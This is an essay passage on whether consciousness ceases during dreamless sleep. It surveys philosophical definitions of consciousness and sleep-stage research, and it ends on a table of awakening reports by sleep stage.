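# Does consciousness switch off during sleep, and is it well enough defined to say so?

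## What does it mean to say that consciousness switches off in sleep?

Sleep is a regular and easily reversed state in which people lie still, respond little to their surroundings, and pass through several distinct patterns of brain activity. Consciousness, in the sense that most concerns philosophers, is experience, such as the taste of coffee, a toothache, or a train of thought. Most people think that experience continues throughout the waking day, returns in odd forms during dreams, and stops completely for some part of the night.

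Philosophers and neuroscientists often use that nightly gap to explain what they mean by "consciousness". In *Consciousness* (2000), a review article for neuroscientists, the philosopher John Searle defined consciousness as inner, qualitative, subjective states of sentience or awareness. On his account, these states start each morning when a person wakes from dreamless sleep, and they last until that person next goes to sleep, becomes comatose or dies. In 2008 the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi wrote that everybody knows consciousness as what "vanishes every night when we fall into a dreamless sleep" and returns when we wake or dream.

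Searle writes as if consciousness ends when we fall asleep, but he must mean dreamless sleep, since the same paragraph counts dreams as a form of consciousness. Tononi specifies dreamless sleep, and he has kept to that view. In *Consciousness and sleep*, Tononi, Boly and Cirelli (2024) hold that a sleeper can lose consciousness and can also regain it, in all its richness, while still cut off from the surroundings.

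Both men define consciousness contrastively, by pointing to a state that supposedly lacks it. Critics object that this is circular, since one has to know already that the dreamless sleeper has no experience. But the contrast is also useful in research. Searle asks the reader to imagine waking from dreamless sleep in a completely dark room, with no train of thought yet and little sensation beyond the weight of the covers. Something in the brain must differ between this bare wakefulness and the unconsciousness just before it, and he says neuroscientists should look for that difference. His plan depends on the sleeper having had no experience at all just before waking. If the sleeper was having some faint experience, the comparison would pick out the brain basis of something else, such as alertness or the ability to form memories.

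### Four claims in one sentence

The statement that consciousness switches off in sleep combines four claims: that consciousness is one property, that some sleep lacks it, that it stops at a particular moment, and that a single subject goes away and the same subject later comes back. Any one of these could be false while the rest were true.

The claim that consciousness switches off in sleep assumes that consciousness is one property, but the word might cover both having experiences and being ready to respond to the world. Even if each stopped sharply, deep sleep lacked both, and the same person lost both at night and recovered them in the morning, the claim would still be problematic. The two could stop at different times, so "when did it stop?" would have two correct answers.

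Or perhaps some faint experience remains in even the deepest sleep. Consciousness could still be a single property with a sharp boundary and a single subject, but people would cross that boundary only in death or deep coma, never in sleep. Berlucchi and Marzi (2019), in *Neuropsychology of Consciousness*, a historical review, report estimates that people dream for 80 per cent of rapid-eye-movement sleep and 50 per cent of other sleep, and conclude that a sleeper is unconscious for only 44 per cent of an average night. This total is correct if rapid-eye-movement sleep makes up a fifth of the night, since its dreamless part is then 4 per cent of the night and the dreamless part of other sleep is 40 per cent. The figure assumes the ordinary view that all dreamless sleep is unconscious, which anyone who suspects that experience continues throughout sleep would question.

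Consciousness could stop completely in sleep without stopping at a definite moment, just as midnight is dark even though dusk has no exact end. In their survey *Spontaneous thoughts and experiences across wakefulness and sleep*, Boulakis, Demertzi and colleagues point out that the brain doesn't fall asleep all at once and that people often don't notice they have dropped off. Neither fact rules out a later stretch of complete blankness. Neither shows that experience itself fades gradually, either, since a slow change in the brain could still make experience stop suddenly at some threshold.

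The remaining idea is that a subject goes away in sleep and comes back on waking. Searle builds part of this into his definition of consciousness, arguing that a conscious state is unified by its nature. If you try to imagine yours broken into 17 parts, he says, you end up imagining 17 centres of consciousness, not one subject with 17 states. The neuroscientists Andreas Bartels and Semir Zeki disagree. They think ordinary consciousness consists of many "micro-consciousnesses", each arising at its own stage of processing in the brain, which the brain then binds together. Searle replies by asking who is supposed to be experiencing all these micro-consciousnesses. If Bartels and Zeki are right, falling asleep might be more like gradually losing many micro-consciousnesses than like a single subject going away.

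The unity Searle describes is also only unity at a single moment. He says consciousness can exist without the organised continuity that memory gives experience from one moment to the next. So someone could accept his definition, agree that experience stops at 1.10 a.m. and starts again at 6.50, and still wonder what makes the subject at 6.50 the same one who was there at 1.10.

### The senses of "conscious"

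Whether any of the four claims is true depends on what "conscious" means. The philosophers Rosenthal and Weisberg, in *Concepts and Definitions of Consciousness*, observe that people most often use the word to mean that a whole creature is awake and responsive to stimulation. They call this creature consciousness, and a creature lacks it when asleep, anaesthetised or comatose. In this sense, consciousness switches off in sleep by definition, even during a vivid nightmare.

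Doctors define consciousness differently. *Event-Related Potential Study of Recovery of Consciousness during Forced Awakening* reproduces the neurologist Adam Zeman's definition, which equates consciousness with the waking state and the abilities to perceive, interact and communicate that normally go with it. Zeman adds that consciousness comes in degrees, from waking through sleep into coma. On this definition, sleep is a lower degree of consciousness, not its absence, so a doctor who follows Zeman and a philosopher who follows Searle could describe the same sleeper in opposite terms while agreeing on all the facts.

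Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself. Thomas Nagel gave the standard formula in 1974: a creature has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature. There is something it is like to be a person with a toothache, but nothing it is like to be a brick. Searle and Tononi clearly use "consciousness" in this sense, since both count dreams as conscious. From here on, "consciousness" alone means phenomenal consciousness.

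Ned Block, who popularised the term "phenomenal consciousness" in the 1990s, distinguished it from access consciousness. Information is access-conscious when a person can report it, reason with it and use it to guide action. The psychologist Bernard Baars developed the related idea that a state is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to its other systems. Phenomenal and access consciousness normally occur together. When you have a toothache, you feel it, and you can also mention it, worry about it and ring the dentist. One of the main disputes in the field is whether a person can have an experience that they can't use in any of these ways. This matters for sleep because the abilities to report and act are the first we lose.

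Creature consciousness is a property of the whole animal, whereas state consciousness is a property of a particular mental state, such as a perception. Psychologists need the distinction because a wide-awake person can have perceptions that aren't conscious. Searle describes a patient known as DB, who had lost part of his field of vision through brain damage. When researchers showed him an X or an O in the blind part, he denied seeing anything, but when they made him guess which letter it was, he was right nearly every time. DB was awake, talking and cooperative, but his perception of the letter was unconscious. Searle also gives the example of a sleeping man, who still has his beliefs although none of them is conscious at the time.

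Rosenthal and Weisberg warn against assuming that a conscious creature must have conscious states. They suggest that, for all anyone knows, a lizard or a frog may be awake and responsive without having any conscious states. Dreams show that it is also wrong to assume that a sleeping creature has none.

Dreams also call for a distinction within phenomenal consciousness. Scheinin, Kantonen and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, call consciousness connected when incoming sensory information shapes it, as in ordinary waking, and disconnected when the brain generates its contents internally, as in most dreams. Someone without any experience is also disconnected from their surroundings, so an observer can easily confuse disconnected consciousness with a lack of consciousness.

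One study of anaesthesia gives good reason to separate unresponsiveness from unconsciousness. Researchers gave 39 healthy men one of two anaesthetic drugs and played them recorded sentences, some of which ended in a word that made no sense. The men were to press a handle on one side for sensible sentences and on the other for nonsense. A man who pressed nothing in response to any of ten sentences counted as unresponsive. The researchers then tried to rouse the men by calling their names and, if necessary, shaking their shoulders, and asked those who came round what had been going on. Most reported experiences, nearly always of something other than the room, so it would have been wrong to assume they were unconscious because they had not responded.

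### A night's sleep

To divide sleep into stages, researchers record voltage changes from the brain through electrodes on the scalp (an electroencephalogram, or EEG) while other electrodes track eye movements and muscle tone. Technicians then apply standard criteria to each 30-second slice of the recording. *A dream EEG and mentation database* (Wong, Herzog and colleagues, 2025), which pools 2,643 awakenings from 505 people, sets out these criteria.

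In a relaxed person with closed eyes, a rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz) dominates the EEG. At sleep onset, stage N1, slower waves of 4 to 7 Hz replace it, and the eyes begin to roll slowly. In N2, or light sleep, the EEG shows spindles, which are short bursts at 12 to 16 Hz, and K-complexes, which are single large waves that stand out from the background. In N3, or deep sleep, it shows trains of tall waves between 0.5 and 4 Hz, the eyes are still, and there is very little muscle tone. These three stages make up non-REM sleep. In the remaining stage, REM or rapid-eye-movement sleep, the EEG waves become small and fast again, much as in waking, while the eyes dart about and the muscles go slack.

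The tall waves of N3 matter most for the question of consciousness. Darracq, Funk and colleagues (2018), in *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia*, explain how they arise. In waking, chemical messengers such as noradrenaline and acetylcholine keep the neurons of the cortex slightly excited, and the neurons fire irregularly and more or less independently. In deep sleep, large populations of neurons alternate together between firing hard and falling silent, which makes the voltage swings big enough to show up as slow waves on the scalp. Many researchers suspect that these shared silences break up communication within the cortex and that experience disappears as a result.

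A sleeper usually passes from N1 through N2 into N3, returns to N2, and then enters REM. This cycle takes roughly 90 minutes and repeats four to six times a night. N3 takes up much of the early cycles and little or none of the last, while the REM periods lengthen towards morning. A person who sleeps from eleven to seven therefore gets most of their N3 sleep before about three and most of their REM sleep after it.

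None of these criteria concerns what the sleeper is experiencing, and there is no stage called "dreamless sleep". This matters because dreaming often happens outside REM, which early sleep researchers thought was rare. Wong and colleagues report that people describe a dream after about 85 per cent of awakenings from REM and between 40 and 60 per cent of awakenings from non-REM, and they conclude that REM is neither necessary nor sufficient for dreaming. A sleeper's sense of how deeply they slept can't stand in for a stage either. In *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure*, a 2026 study of awakenings from N2, volunteers rated their sleep as deeper when they had just been experiencing something than when they reported nothing.

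"Dreamless" is itself ambiguous. In everyday speech a dream is a story with scenery, but Wong and colleagues use the word for any experience a person recalls from sleep, even a stray thought or a static image. A night without stories could therefore be full of dreams in their sense. If sleep is dreamless in their sense, the person recalls nothing from it but may still have had experiences. Searle and Tononi need "dreamless" to mean sleep with no experience of any kind, which a technician can't read off the recording and a sleeper can't establish just by reporting it.

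### Five cases

The table compares five people across the senses of "conscious". It splits creature consciousness into being awake and being responsive, because a person can be one without the other. Phenomenal and state consciousness share a column, because anyone having an experience is thereby in at least one conscious mental state.

| | Awake | Responsive | Creature consciousness (both) | Phenomenal and state consciousness | Access consciousness | Connected consciousness |
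|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert waker | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| REM dreamer | no | no | no | yes | disputed | no |
| N3 sleeper who wakes with nothing to report | no | no | no | disputed | no | no |
| Sleepwalker | disputed | yes | disputed | disputed | disputed | disputed |
| Patient who is awake but unresponsive | yes | no | no | disputed | disputed | disputed |

Dreamers are asleep and unresponsive but have experiences, so neither sleep nor unresponsiveness amounts to a lack of experience. Access is harder to settle. Dreamers reason badly and usually can't act or speak, but they can often describe the dream a moment later, and lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, can signal to an experimenter with deliberate eye movements while still asleep. The "No" under "responsive" is a slight simplification for all sleepers, because Boulakis and colleagues stress that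 responsiveness drops steeply at sleep onset but does not vanish.

A sleepwalker responds to his surroundings without being ordinarily awake. He opens a door and walks round a chair, so his brain is taking in the room and using that information, but this doesn't show that he experiences the room. Berlucchi and Marzi think that dreaming consciousness is probably absent in sleepwalkers, and note that courts have acquitted sleepwalkers of crimes on the ground that they were temporarily unconscious. Even calling a sleepwalker asleep is doubtful, as the title of one review of such mixed states of sleep and waking, *Awake or Sleeping?*, suggests.

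The patient in the last row has had a severe brain injury. His eyes open and close in cycles of sleep and waking, but he makes no meaningful response to anyone. Doctors call this the vegetative state or unresponsive wakefulness. The row is full of "disputed" because, although most such patients may well have no experience, a few have changed their brain activity when asked to, which implies that they heard and understood. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a 2026 review, lists what a person needs in order to obey a spoken command: they must perceive it, be alert enough, select an action and have a working route from brain to muscle. A failure to respond doesn't show which of these is missing. People with locked-in syndrome have lost only the route to the muscles. They are fully conscious, and many can communicate only by blinking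 or moving their eyes up and down.

Searle's and Tononi's definitions depend on the sleeper in N3. Darracq and colleagues found that people woken from N3 report no experience 77 per cent of the time. A sleeper who reports none clearly lacks access consciousness, because nothing in their mind reached speech or planning, either during the sleep or after it. Researchers disagree about whether such a sleeper had any experience. Darracq and colleagues count a report of no experience as unconsciousness, while Wong and colleagues say it means either unconsciousness or a failure to recall. *Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?* (Nilsen, Juel and colleagues, 2022) goes further and questions whether deep sleep should be labelled "unconscious" at all, since behaviour and reports can both mislead and people do sometimes describe experiences from it. All of them agree on what the sleeper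 said and what the EEG showed, but they disagree about whether the sleeper had no experience or only remembers none.

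## Can consciousness be defined without assuming that deep sleep lacks it?

More evidence about the N3 sleeper can help only if the meaning of "conscious" doesn't already settle whether he is conscious. If the word meant "not in dreamless sleep", there would be nothing left to find out about him, and the claim that consciousness switches off at night would be trivially true, like the claim that bachelors are unmarried. Searle and Tononi both mention dreamless sleep when they introduce the word, so we should ask whether it can be defined without that mention.

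### Three things "well defined" can mean

The complaint that consciousness isn't well defined could mean any of three things. It could mean that the word doesn't refer to a single property, so two people who use it may be talking about different things. It could mean that the word does refer to a single property, but in some cases there is no fact about whether a creature has it. Or it could mean that there is always a fact, but nobody has a procedure for discovering it.

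A word can refer to a single property long before anyone has a good test for it. People talked about water for thousands of years before chemists discovered, in the late eighteenth century, that it is made of hydrogen and oxygen. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that such words refer to the substance itself, whatever speakers know about it, so a Roman who said *aqua* was already talking about H2O. If someone had sold him a clear, drinkable liquid with a different composition, he would have been wrong to call it water, although he had no way of knowing.

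Temperature may be a closer parallel. People could tell a hot bath from a cold one before anyone built a thermometer. Early thermometers disagreed, partly because different liquids expand differently as they warm, and physicists had to decide which to trust without a perfect thermometer to check against. It still made sense to ask which was more accurate. If it were meaningless to ask about experience in N3 because no instrument detects it, it would have been meaningless to ask about temperature in 1500 for the same reason.

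Even when a word picks out one thing, there may be cases with no answer. Probably no exact amount of mud turns a puddle of water into something else, and sleep onset might be a borderline case of the same kind. But a procedure can give an answer in every case and still be wrong. Suppose a hospital counts a patient as conscious if and only if he squeezes a nurse's hand when she asks. This rule misclassifies dreamers and people with locked-in syndrome as unconscious. Anyone who calls the rule wrong must mean something by "conscious" other than passing the test.

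So the lack of a test for experience in deep sleep doesn't make the question a bad one. But the comparison with water shows only that "consciousness" could refer to a single thing that nobody can yet detect, not that it does.

### The circularity objection

In *Does Consciousness Disappear in Dreamless Sleep?* (2016), Windt, Nielsen and Thompson challenge what they call the "default view", that sleepers have experiences mainly or only when they dream and that consciousness fades or disappears in dreamless sleep. They argue that experiences other than dreams can occur in every stage of sleep. They note that their argument doesn't apply to anyone who defines dreamless sleep as unconscious. This exception leads to the main logical objection to the sleep definition.

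Suppose a volunteer wakes from N3 and says that she was aware of existing and of time passing, with no scene or story. Her report seems to be evidence of consciousness in dreamless sleep. But a researcher who strictly defines consciousness as what disappears in dreamless sleep can reply that she wasn't really conscious, because she was in dreamless sleep, or that her sleep wasn't really dreamless, because she was conscious. He never has to give up the claim that dreamless sleep is unconscious, whatever anyone reports. Thompson, in *Dreamless Sleep, the Embodied Mind, and Consciousness* (2015), concludes that the definition is unacceptable as it stands, and that researchers may have to revise it heavily or abandon it.

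How circular the slogan is depends on what "dreamless" means. If dreaming covers any mental activity during sleep, then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming*, the definition rules out any experience in dreamless sleep. The claim that such sleep lacks consciousness is then true but uninformative. Windt and colleagues prefer to reserve "dream" for the experience of being present in a hallucinated world. On their usage, a sleeper who is merely thinking about tomorrow's exam is conscious but not dreaming, so the claim is false if such sleepers exist. Many researchers, though, use "dreamless sleep" as another name for N3. The claim is then empirical, and doubtful because some people report experiences when woken from N3. The slogan sounds both undeniable and informative because it is easy to shift from the first meaning to the last.

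Some historical evidence also suggests that consciousness doesn't mean "what dreamless sleep lacks". Thompson describes a long dispute in classical India, in which the Advaita Vedānta and Yoga schools held that consciousness continues through dreamless sleep and the Nyāya school denied it. If absence in dreamless sleep had been part of the concept, the first view would have contradicted itself, and the Nyāya philosophers could have said so. Instead they offered a rival explanation of how people know, on waking, that they slept soundly. The dispute was in Sanskrit, so it can't settle what an English word means, but English-speaking readers can follow it without finding either side incoherent.

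### How a false contrast can still teach a word

Searle and Tononi have a fairly good answer available. They can say that they weren't defining "consciousness", and were only using sleep as a contrast to draw attention to something their readers already knew. Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, draws the distinction they need. If people say that consciousness has a property that nothing actually has, it follows that consciousness doesn't exist only if the property is part of the definition. If they were describing something they had already identified, they were just wrong about it. Even when the property is part of the definition, Niikawa adds, people may be able to repair the definition by removing the property.

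A parent might explain "water" to a child as the stuff that lakes have and deserts don't. Desert sand does contain a little water, so the explanation is false, but the child has still learned the right word. When she hears about the sand, she will conclude that deserts are wetter than she thought, not that she misunderstood the word. In the same way, a person could learn "consciousness" from Tononi's sentence and later find out that consciousness never quite vanishes.

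This works only because the child has also seen and drunk water. If she knew only that lakes have more of it than deserts, she could take "water" to mean fish or mosquitoes. Similarly, alertness, muscle tone, and the ability to answer questions and form memories all go away at night and come back in the morning. Tononi's mention of dreams excludes some of these, such as muscle tone, but it is less good at excluding memory, since the dreams people know about are the ones they remember. If deep sleepers had faint experiences and forgot them at once, what vanished every night would be the ability to form memories, and someone who learned the word "consciousness" from the contrast alone would wrongly take it to mean that ability.

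The answer also protects only the meaning of the word. Searle's research plan still depends on the contrast being true, and the circularity objection still fully applies to a researcher who labels N3 "unconscious" as an operational criterion and then treats the label as a result.

### "Something it is like"

Nagel's formula doesn't refer to sleep, and it leaves open whether a person in N3 is conscious. Thompson uses Nagel's phrase when he suggests that there may be something it is like to be deeply asleep, and people who disagree with him can use the same phrase to say so. If they are right, the absence of consciousness in deep sleep is a discovery, not part of the definition.

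A common complaint is that the formula is empty, because "what it is like", "experience" and "phenomenal" only explain each other. Niikawa reports that philosophers disagree about whether "what it is like" is a technical term. David Lewis and Alex Byrne think it is. If so, it needs a technical explanation, and that explanation will be the real definition. Daniel Stoljar treats the phrase as ordinary English, and on his analysis a state is phenomenally conscious when being in it is enough to make the person feel some way. Niikawa illustrates the ordinary sense by comparing a headache, which makes a person feel something, with a hair falling out, which doesn't.

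On that definition, the claim about sleep means that nothing going on in an N3 sleeper feels like anything to her, any more than a falling hair does. The definition won't help a person who doesn't already understand "feel", but definitions in words have to stop somewhere, and at that point people usually turn to examples.

### Definition by example

In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016), Schwitzgebel defines consciousness by listing what counts and what doesn't, as a person might explain "furniture" by mentioning tables, chairs and lamps and then ruling out doors, sinks and vacuum cleaners. He doesn't think anyone can build the concept out of simpler ones, as one can define a rectangle as a right-angled quadrilateral. He also rejects defining consciousness by its function, as one can define a heart as the organ that pumps blood, because researchers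 disagree about what that function is, or whether it has one.

His positive examples include the sights and sounds you are having now, the colours you see when you press your palms against your closed eyes, "Happy Birthday" sung in your head, fear after a near miss on the road, the thought "what a jerk!", and dreams. His negative examples include the growth of your fingernails, the absorption of fat in your gut, and your standing intention to stop for lunch at 11.45. They also include a picture that flashes up for a few milliseconds before a second image masks it, even if the picture affects what you do later. Consciousness is the feature most obvious to common sense that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack.

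Including dreams among the positive examples rules out the reading on which "conscious" means awake or responsive. The philosopher Norman Malcolm argued in the 1950s that dreams are not experiences during sleep at all, though few philosophers now agree with him. Even if he were right, Schwitzgebel's definition could still work, because he requires only that most of the positive examples share the feature.

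Schwitzgebel lists deep sleep last among his negative examples, and he hedges it, writing only that people normally think dreamless sleep involves no consciousness. His definition doesn't need the example. He leaves contentious cases off both lists, such as whether you constantly feel your feet in your shoes or whether a snail feels a touch on its eyestalk, because he wants a concept that allows people to wonder about such things. Dreamless sleep is now contentious too, and the fingernails and the masked picture give a learner enough contrast without it.

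Suppose someone keeps deep sleep on the list of negative examples, and deep sleepers turn out to have experiences. Schwitzgebel considers this kind of mistake when discussing panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere in nature. He says people could still use the word "consciousness" for the feature that the positive examples have and that they wrongly assumed the negative ones lacked. So his definition, with or without the sleep example, leaves it to be discovered whether deep sleepers lack consciousness.

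The list has a weakness that matters for sleep. All its positive examples are experiences that people can notice, remember or call up, since otherwise nobody could offer them as examples. Reportability could be incidental, like the blue ink in Schwitzgebel's illustration of a father who draws rectangles for his daughter and can trust her not to conclude that rectangles have to be blue. But experience and reportable experience both fit the examples, and some theorists think that only reportable experience exists.

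Schwitzgebel replies that he doesn't mean a theorist's construction, such as access to some central system in the brain, and that where two concepts seem equally obvious he means the one that settles fewer questions in advance. That choice is reasonable, but a researcher could instead use "conscious" only for reportable experience. A sleeper who could not have reported anything would then be unconscious by definition.

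### Consciousness as a natural kind

Gold, water and tigers are natural kinds, groupings that exist in nature whether or not anyone has a word for them. If consciousness is a natural kind too, people can define the word by pointing to clear cases, then use research to find out what those cases have in common. The philosopher Jesse Prinz takes a similar view. Frankish (2016) reports in *Not Disillusioned* that Prinz thinks people learn words for experiences by pointing rather than by description, so if the examples share a brain process, the words refer to that process.

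Niikawa uses an analogy with naming an animal. Two people who have never heard of koalas see one in an Australian park and decide to call that kind of animal a "hug devil". They have named a species without knowing any biology. Which other creatures count as hug devils may depend on the animal's biological nature or on the namers' own ability to recognise hug devils. Niikawa mentions both views for words about experience and does not choose between them.

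The choice makes a large difference for deep sleep. If nature determines what counts as experience, an N3 sleeper has experiences as long as his brain is in the right kind of state, even if neither he nor anyone else would ever recognise them as experiences. Researchers would then have to discover whether N3 brains are in such a state, as chemists discovered which clear liquids are water. If a state counts as an experience only when someone could recognise it as one, the claim that a sleeper without any possible memory was unconscious is close to true by definition.

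Tononi's own theory shows how research might coherently correct the contrast it began with. He identifies consciousness with integrated information, which is roughly the number of possible states available to a system as a whole. Thompson points out that even a photodiode, a simple light detector, has a little of it. On this theory, consciousness either disappears in deep sleep or drops to a very low level. If it only drops, the theory implies that Tononi's opening sentence, which says that consciousness vanishes every night, was an exaggeration.

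The analogy with water could still fail. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, denies that people simply point at their experiences. When he looks at a flower and thinks about his experience of red, he takes himself to be aware of an inner display of colour, unlike anything on the petals or in his brain. Frankish similarly argues against Prinz that a person can learn a word by pointing and still attach a description to it.

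If the word "consciousness" carries a description as well as picking out examples, a brain process common to all the examples might not be consciousness. The word "witch" worked this way. Villagers taught it to children partly by pointing at particular women, but it also meant somebody with magical powers. Historians can find out what those women had in common, such as poverty or quarrels with their neighbours, but that wouldn't show that there were witches. If "consciousness" is similar, finding the shared brain process in N3, or failing to find it, wouldn't settle whether the sleeper was conscious.

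### Illusionism

Frankish thinks that consciousness, as many philosophers describe it, is no more real than witchcraft. He accepts that people see colours, feel pain and can tell by looking inward that they do, but he denies that these states have phenomenal properties, meaning private, indescribable inner qualities over and above what the brain is doing. In his view, which he calls illusionism, introspection gives people a simplified and distorted picture of their own brain processes, which they mistake for a direct view of such qualities.

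If he is right, consciousness in the rich sense is absent from deep sleep, but it is also absent from waking experiences such as a toothache. Falling asleep would then make no difference to it, and few people would care about the claim that it is absent at night.

Frankish does accept a thinner sense. In reply to Schwitzgebel, he says the list of examples picks out what theories of consciousness ought to explain, but he thinks the definition is so innocent that an illusionist can accept it too. The examples might have in common that each one disposes people to judge that they are having experiences with special inner qualities. Schwitzgebel had already objected to that suggestion, because he can wonder whether a snail is conscious without supposing that it makes judgements about its experiences. The objection also applies to a person in N3, who presumably isn't judging anything about his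 experiences either.

Illusionism's implications for sleep depend on what the illusion is, and Frankish discusses two possibilities in his reply to the psychologist Susan Blackmore. She doubts that there is a continuous stream of consciousness even in waking life. People find an experience whenever they check, but she thinks nobody can tell whether one was there before they checked. Frankish answers that if the illusion consists in looking inward and judging that one is having an experience, it isn't continuous. It would then be missing in N3, and also during much of an afternoon spent absorbed in a film. But the illusion might instead consist in the brain's constant monitoring of its own activity, below the level of judgement. This could continue all day, and researchers would have to find out whether it continues in N3. An illusionist can therefore treat the absence of consciousness in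 the thin sense during deep sleep as a discovery about how the brain monitors itself, with no further question about inner qualities.

Niikawa thinks illusionists and their opponents mostly disagree about words. Frankish doubts that something special exists, while his opponents insist that something ordinary does. The two sides don't really disagree, on any single sense of "phenomenal consciousness", about whether one could reasonably doubt that it exists. That seems right about headaches. If so, sleep researchers can ask whether N3 sleep feels like anything in the ordinary sense without first refuting Frankish.

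### Does the word cover many things?

Another worry is that the examples have nothing in particular in common. In *A dialogue with Ordinary Person Keith* (2023), Frankish imagines asking an ordinary person what all his experiences share and getting no real answer, because seeing blue is just seeing blue and feeling pain is just feeling pain. This objection is weaker than it looks, since people could tell water from oil for thousands of years without being able to say what all water had in common. But Schwitzgebel admits his definition would fail if the examples were a hodgepodge, and several writers think they are.

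Georges Rey, whose view Frankish summarises sympathetically, compares talk of consciousness with talk of the sky. Both serve everyday purposes, and neither fits smoothly into science. It can be true that the sky was grey this morning, but there is no point in trying to measure exactly where the sky ends. On this view, "he was unconscious all night" might be true in the same way, but asking whether some trace of consciousness remains in N3 would be confused. Kathleen Wilkes argued in the 1980s that psychology could do without the word, partly because other languages had managed without an exact equivalent. Elizabeth Irvine has argued more recently that "consciousness" isn't a workable scientific concept, because researchers' measures of it don't converge on one phenomenon. Wilkes and Irvine would replace the question about N3 with narrower ones about particular abilities and processes.

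In *consciousness as a conflationary alliance term* (2023), the mathematician Andrew Critch recalls asking about thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by consciousness. The conversations took place between 2008 and 2018 and typically lasted one to three hours. He asked people whether they were conscious and how they could tell, then had them describe what they had found in themselves. When they offered near-synonyms such as "awareness" or "experience", he pressed them to describe its structure instead. He lists 17 answers, ranging from introspection and pleasure and pain to the sense of which way is up, and none came from more than about three people. More than 80 per cent of the time, people seemed surprised by what the others had told him.

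These answers have different implications for sleep. About two people said that consciousness was the feeling of being awake, and contrasted it with dreamless sleep, in which they had no memory or sense of existing. By that definition, dreams would be unconscious too, except perhaps when someone dreams of having woken up. A nightmare certainly counts as conscious if consciousness is pleasure and pain, but many nightmares may not if it is introspection.

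Critch kept few notes and says he is reporting from memory. The bigger problem is that he ruled out the words most people would use to explain what they meant. If he had asked thirty people to explain what a clock is by describing its moving parts, some would have described pendulums and others quartz crystals, but they would all have meant the same thing by "clock". His respondents may have given him 17 theories of one thing. The interviews are therefore weak evidence that "consciousness" has 17 meanings, but they do suggest that two people can argue for some time about whether a sleeper is conscious before noticing that they mean different things.

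In *Phenomenal consciousness so-called*, the philosopher Austen Clark argues that the technical term "phenomenal consciousness" is itself ambiguous. He holds that the states it covers are not all of one basic kind but "a ragtag lot" of differing complexity, which people have grouped together because of the ambiguity. If he is right, the claim that consciousness is absent in deep sleep is confused until somebody says which states it is about. Pain, imagery, thought and the bare sense of existing might not all stop together, and a researcher who suspected this would do better to ask a woken sleeper about each separately.

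## What do people report when they are woken from sleep?

Researchers can't interview someone in deep sleep (N3), so they wake her and ask what she was experiencing just beforehand. How often people answer "nothing" depends on the stage of sleep, how the question is worded and how researchers treat vague answers. For N2, which takes up about half the night, the share of "nothing" answers ranges from 22 to 58 per cent between laboratories. In 2026 one laboratory asked a further question of people who had answered "nothing". About half the time, they then said they had been aware of being alive, of the present moment or of time passing.

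### Serial awakening

In older studies of dreaming, which concentrated on REM sleep, researchers woke each volunteer at most four or five times a night. In serial awakening, they wake the same person far more often and ask the same questions each time. Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm*, woke seven healthy people every 15 to 30 minutes, whatever their stage of sleep, over a total of 44 nights in the laboratory.

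The extra awakenings let researchers compare brain activity with and without reported experience in the same person and the same stage of sleep. A REM dreamer's brain differs in many ways from that of an N3 sleeper who reports nothing, and most of those differences may have no connection with experience. If researchers instead wake one woman from N2 ten times and she describes something on six of those occasions, they can compare her brain activity before those six awakenings with that before the other four.

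The volunteer goes to sleep wearing EEG electrodes. Once she has spent some minutes in the chosen sleep stage, a computer plays a 1.5-second alarm and the researchers question her. In *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness*, Nieminen and colleagues (2016) woke people as many as 16 times a night and said, "Tell me everything that was going through your mind before the alarm sound". The volunteers in *Fear in dreams and in wakefulness* had to describe "the last thing going through your mind prior to the alarm sound". Neither wording mentions dreams, so a volunteer who had been thinking about her shopping doesn't have to decide whether that was a dream.

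Neither wording can detect a short blank, however. Suppose a sleeper dreams about a train until 2.10 and then experiences nothing until the alarm goes off at 2.14. The last thing she remembers is the train, and she can't notice the four empty minutes after it, so she says the train was going through her mind and the researchers record an experience.

Researchers sort the answers into three types, which Wong and colleagues define for their database. In a report of experience, the volunteer recalls something specific, even if only a single image or thought. In a report of experience without recall, often called a white dream, she has a strong impression that she was experiencing something but can't recall any of it. In a report of no experience, she recalls nothing and has no such impression. Nieminen and colleagues asked volunteers who gave either of the last two answers whether they were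 sure, then told them to go back to sleep. Volunteers who remembered something answered more questions about it before going back to sleep.

Such frequent waking breaks up people's sleep. Wong and colleagues note that a groggy person may report badly and that details fade with time, so researchers ask for reports immediately after waking people.

### From REM dreaming to dreams in every stage

In 1953 Eugene Aserinsky and Nathaniel Kleitman described the regular periods of rapid eye movement that give REM sleep its name. Four years later Kleitman and William Dement proposed using eye movements to study dreams objectively. According to Windt and colleagues, early researchers believed that dreaming was closely tied to REM sleep and that slow-wave sleep generally involved a loss of consciousness. If that had been right, a technician could have told from a recording whether someone was dreaming,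 without waking them.

Many later studies, including one by David Foulkes in 1962, also found dream reports outside REM sleep. The dispute that followed was partly about the definition of a dream. Some researchers counted any mental activity during sleep, while others required a complex hallucination, so a study's figure for non-REM dreaming depended partly on the definition it used.

In a 2000 review, Tore Nielsen suggested that fragments of REM-like brain activity might occur during non-REM sleep without meeting the standard criteria for REM, and that non-REM dreams might occur during these episodes of "covert REM". This would preserve the link between dreaming and REM. Wong and colleagues, who use his review as one source for the REM and non-REM dreaming rates they quote, found that non-REM sleep just before a reported experience looked slightly more like waking. They raise the possibility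 of "covert wake" instead.

The 77 per cent rate of no experience that Darracq and colleagues give for N3 comes from the 2013 serial awakening study. For N2 they give 58 per cent, while 82 per cent of awakenings from REM produced a dream. These figures seem to support the ordinary view that deep sleepers are mostly unconscious. The database that Wong and colleagues have assembled from 20 separate datasets suggests a smaller difference between the stages. Their breakdown by stage covers 1,550 of the 2,643 awakenings:

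| Stage before waking | Awakenings | Experience | Experience without recall | No experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 110 | 88% | 1% | 11% |
| N2 | 861 | 56% | 8% | 36% |
| N3 | 64 | 48% | 11% | 41% |
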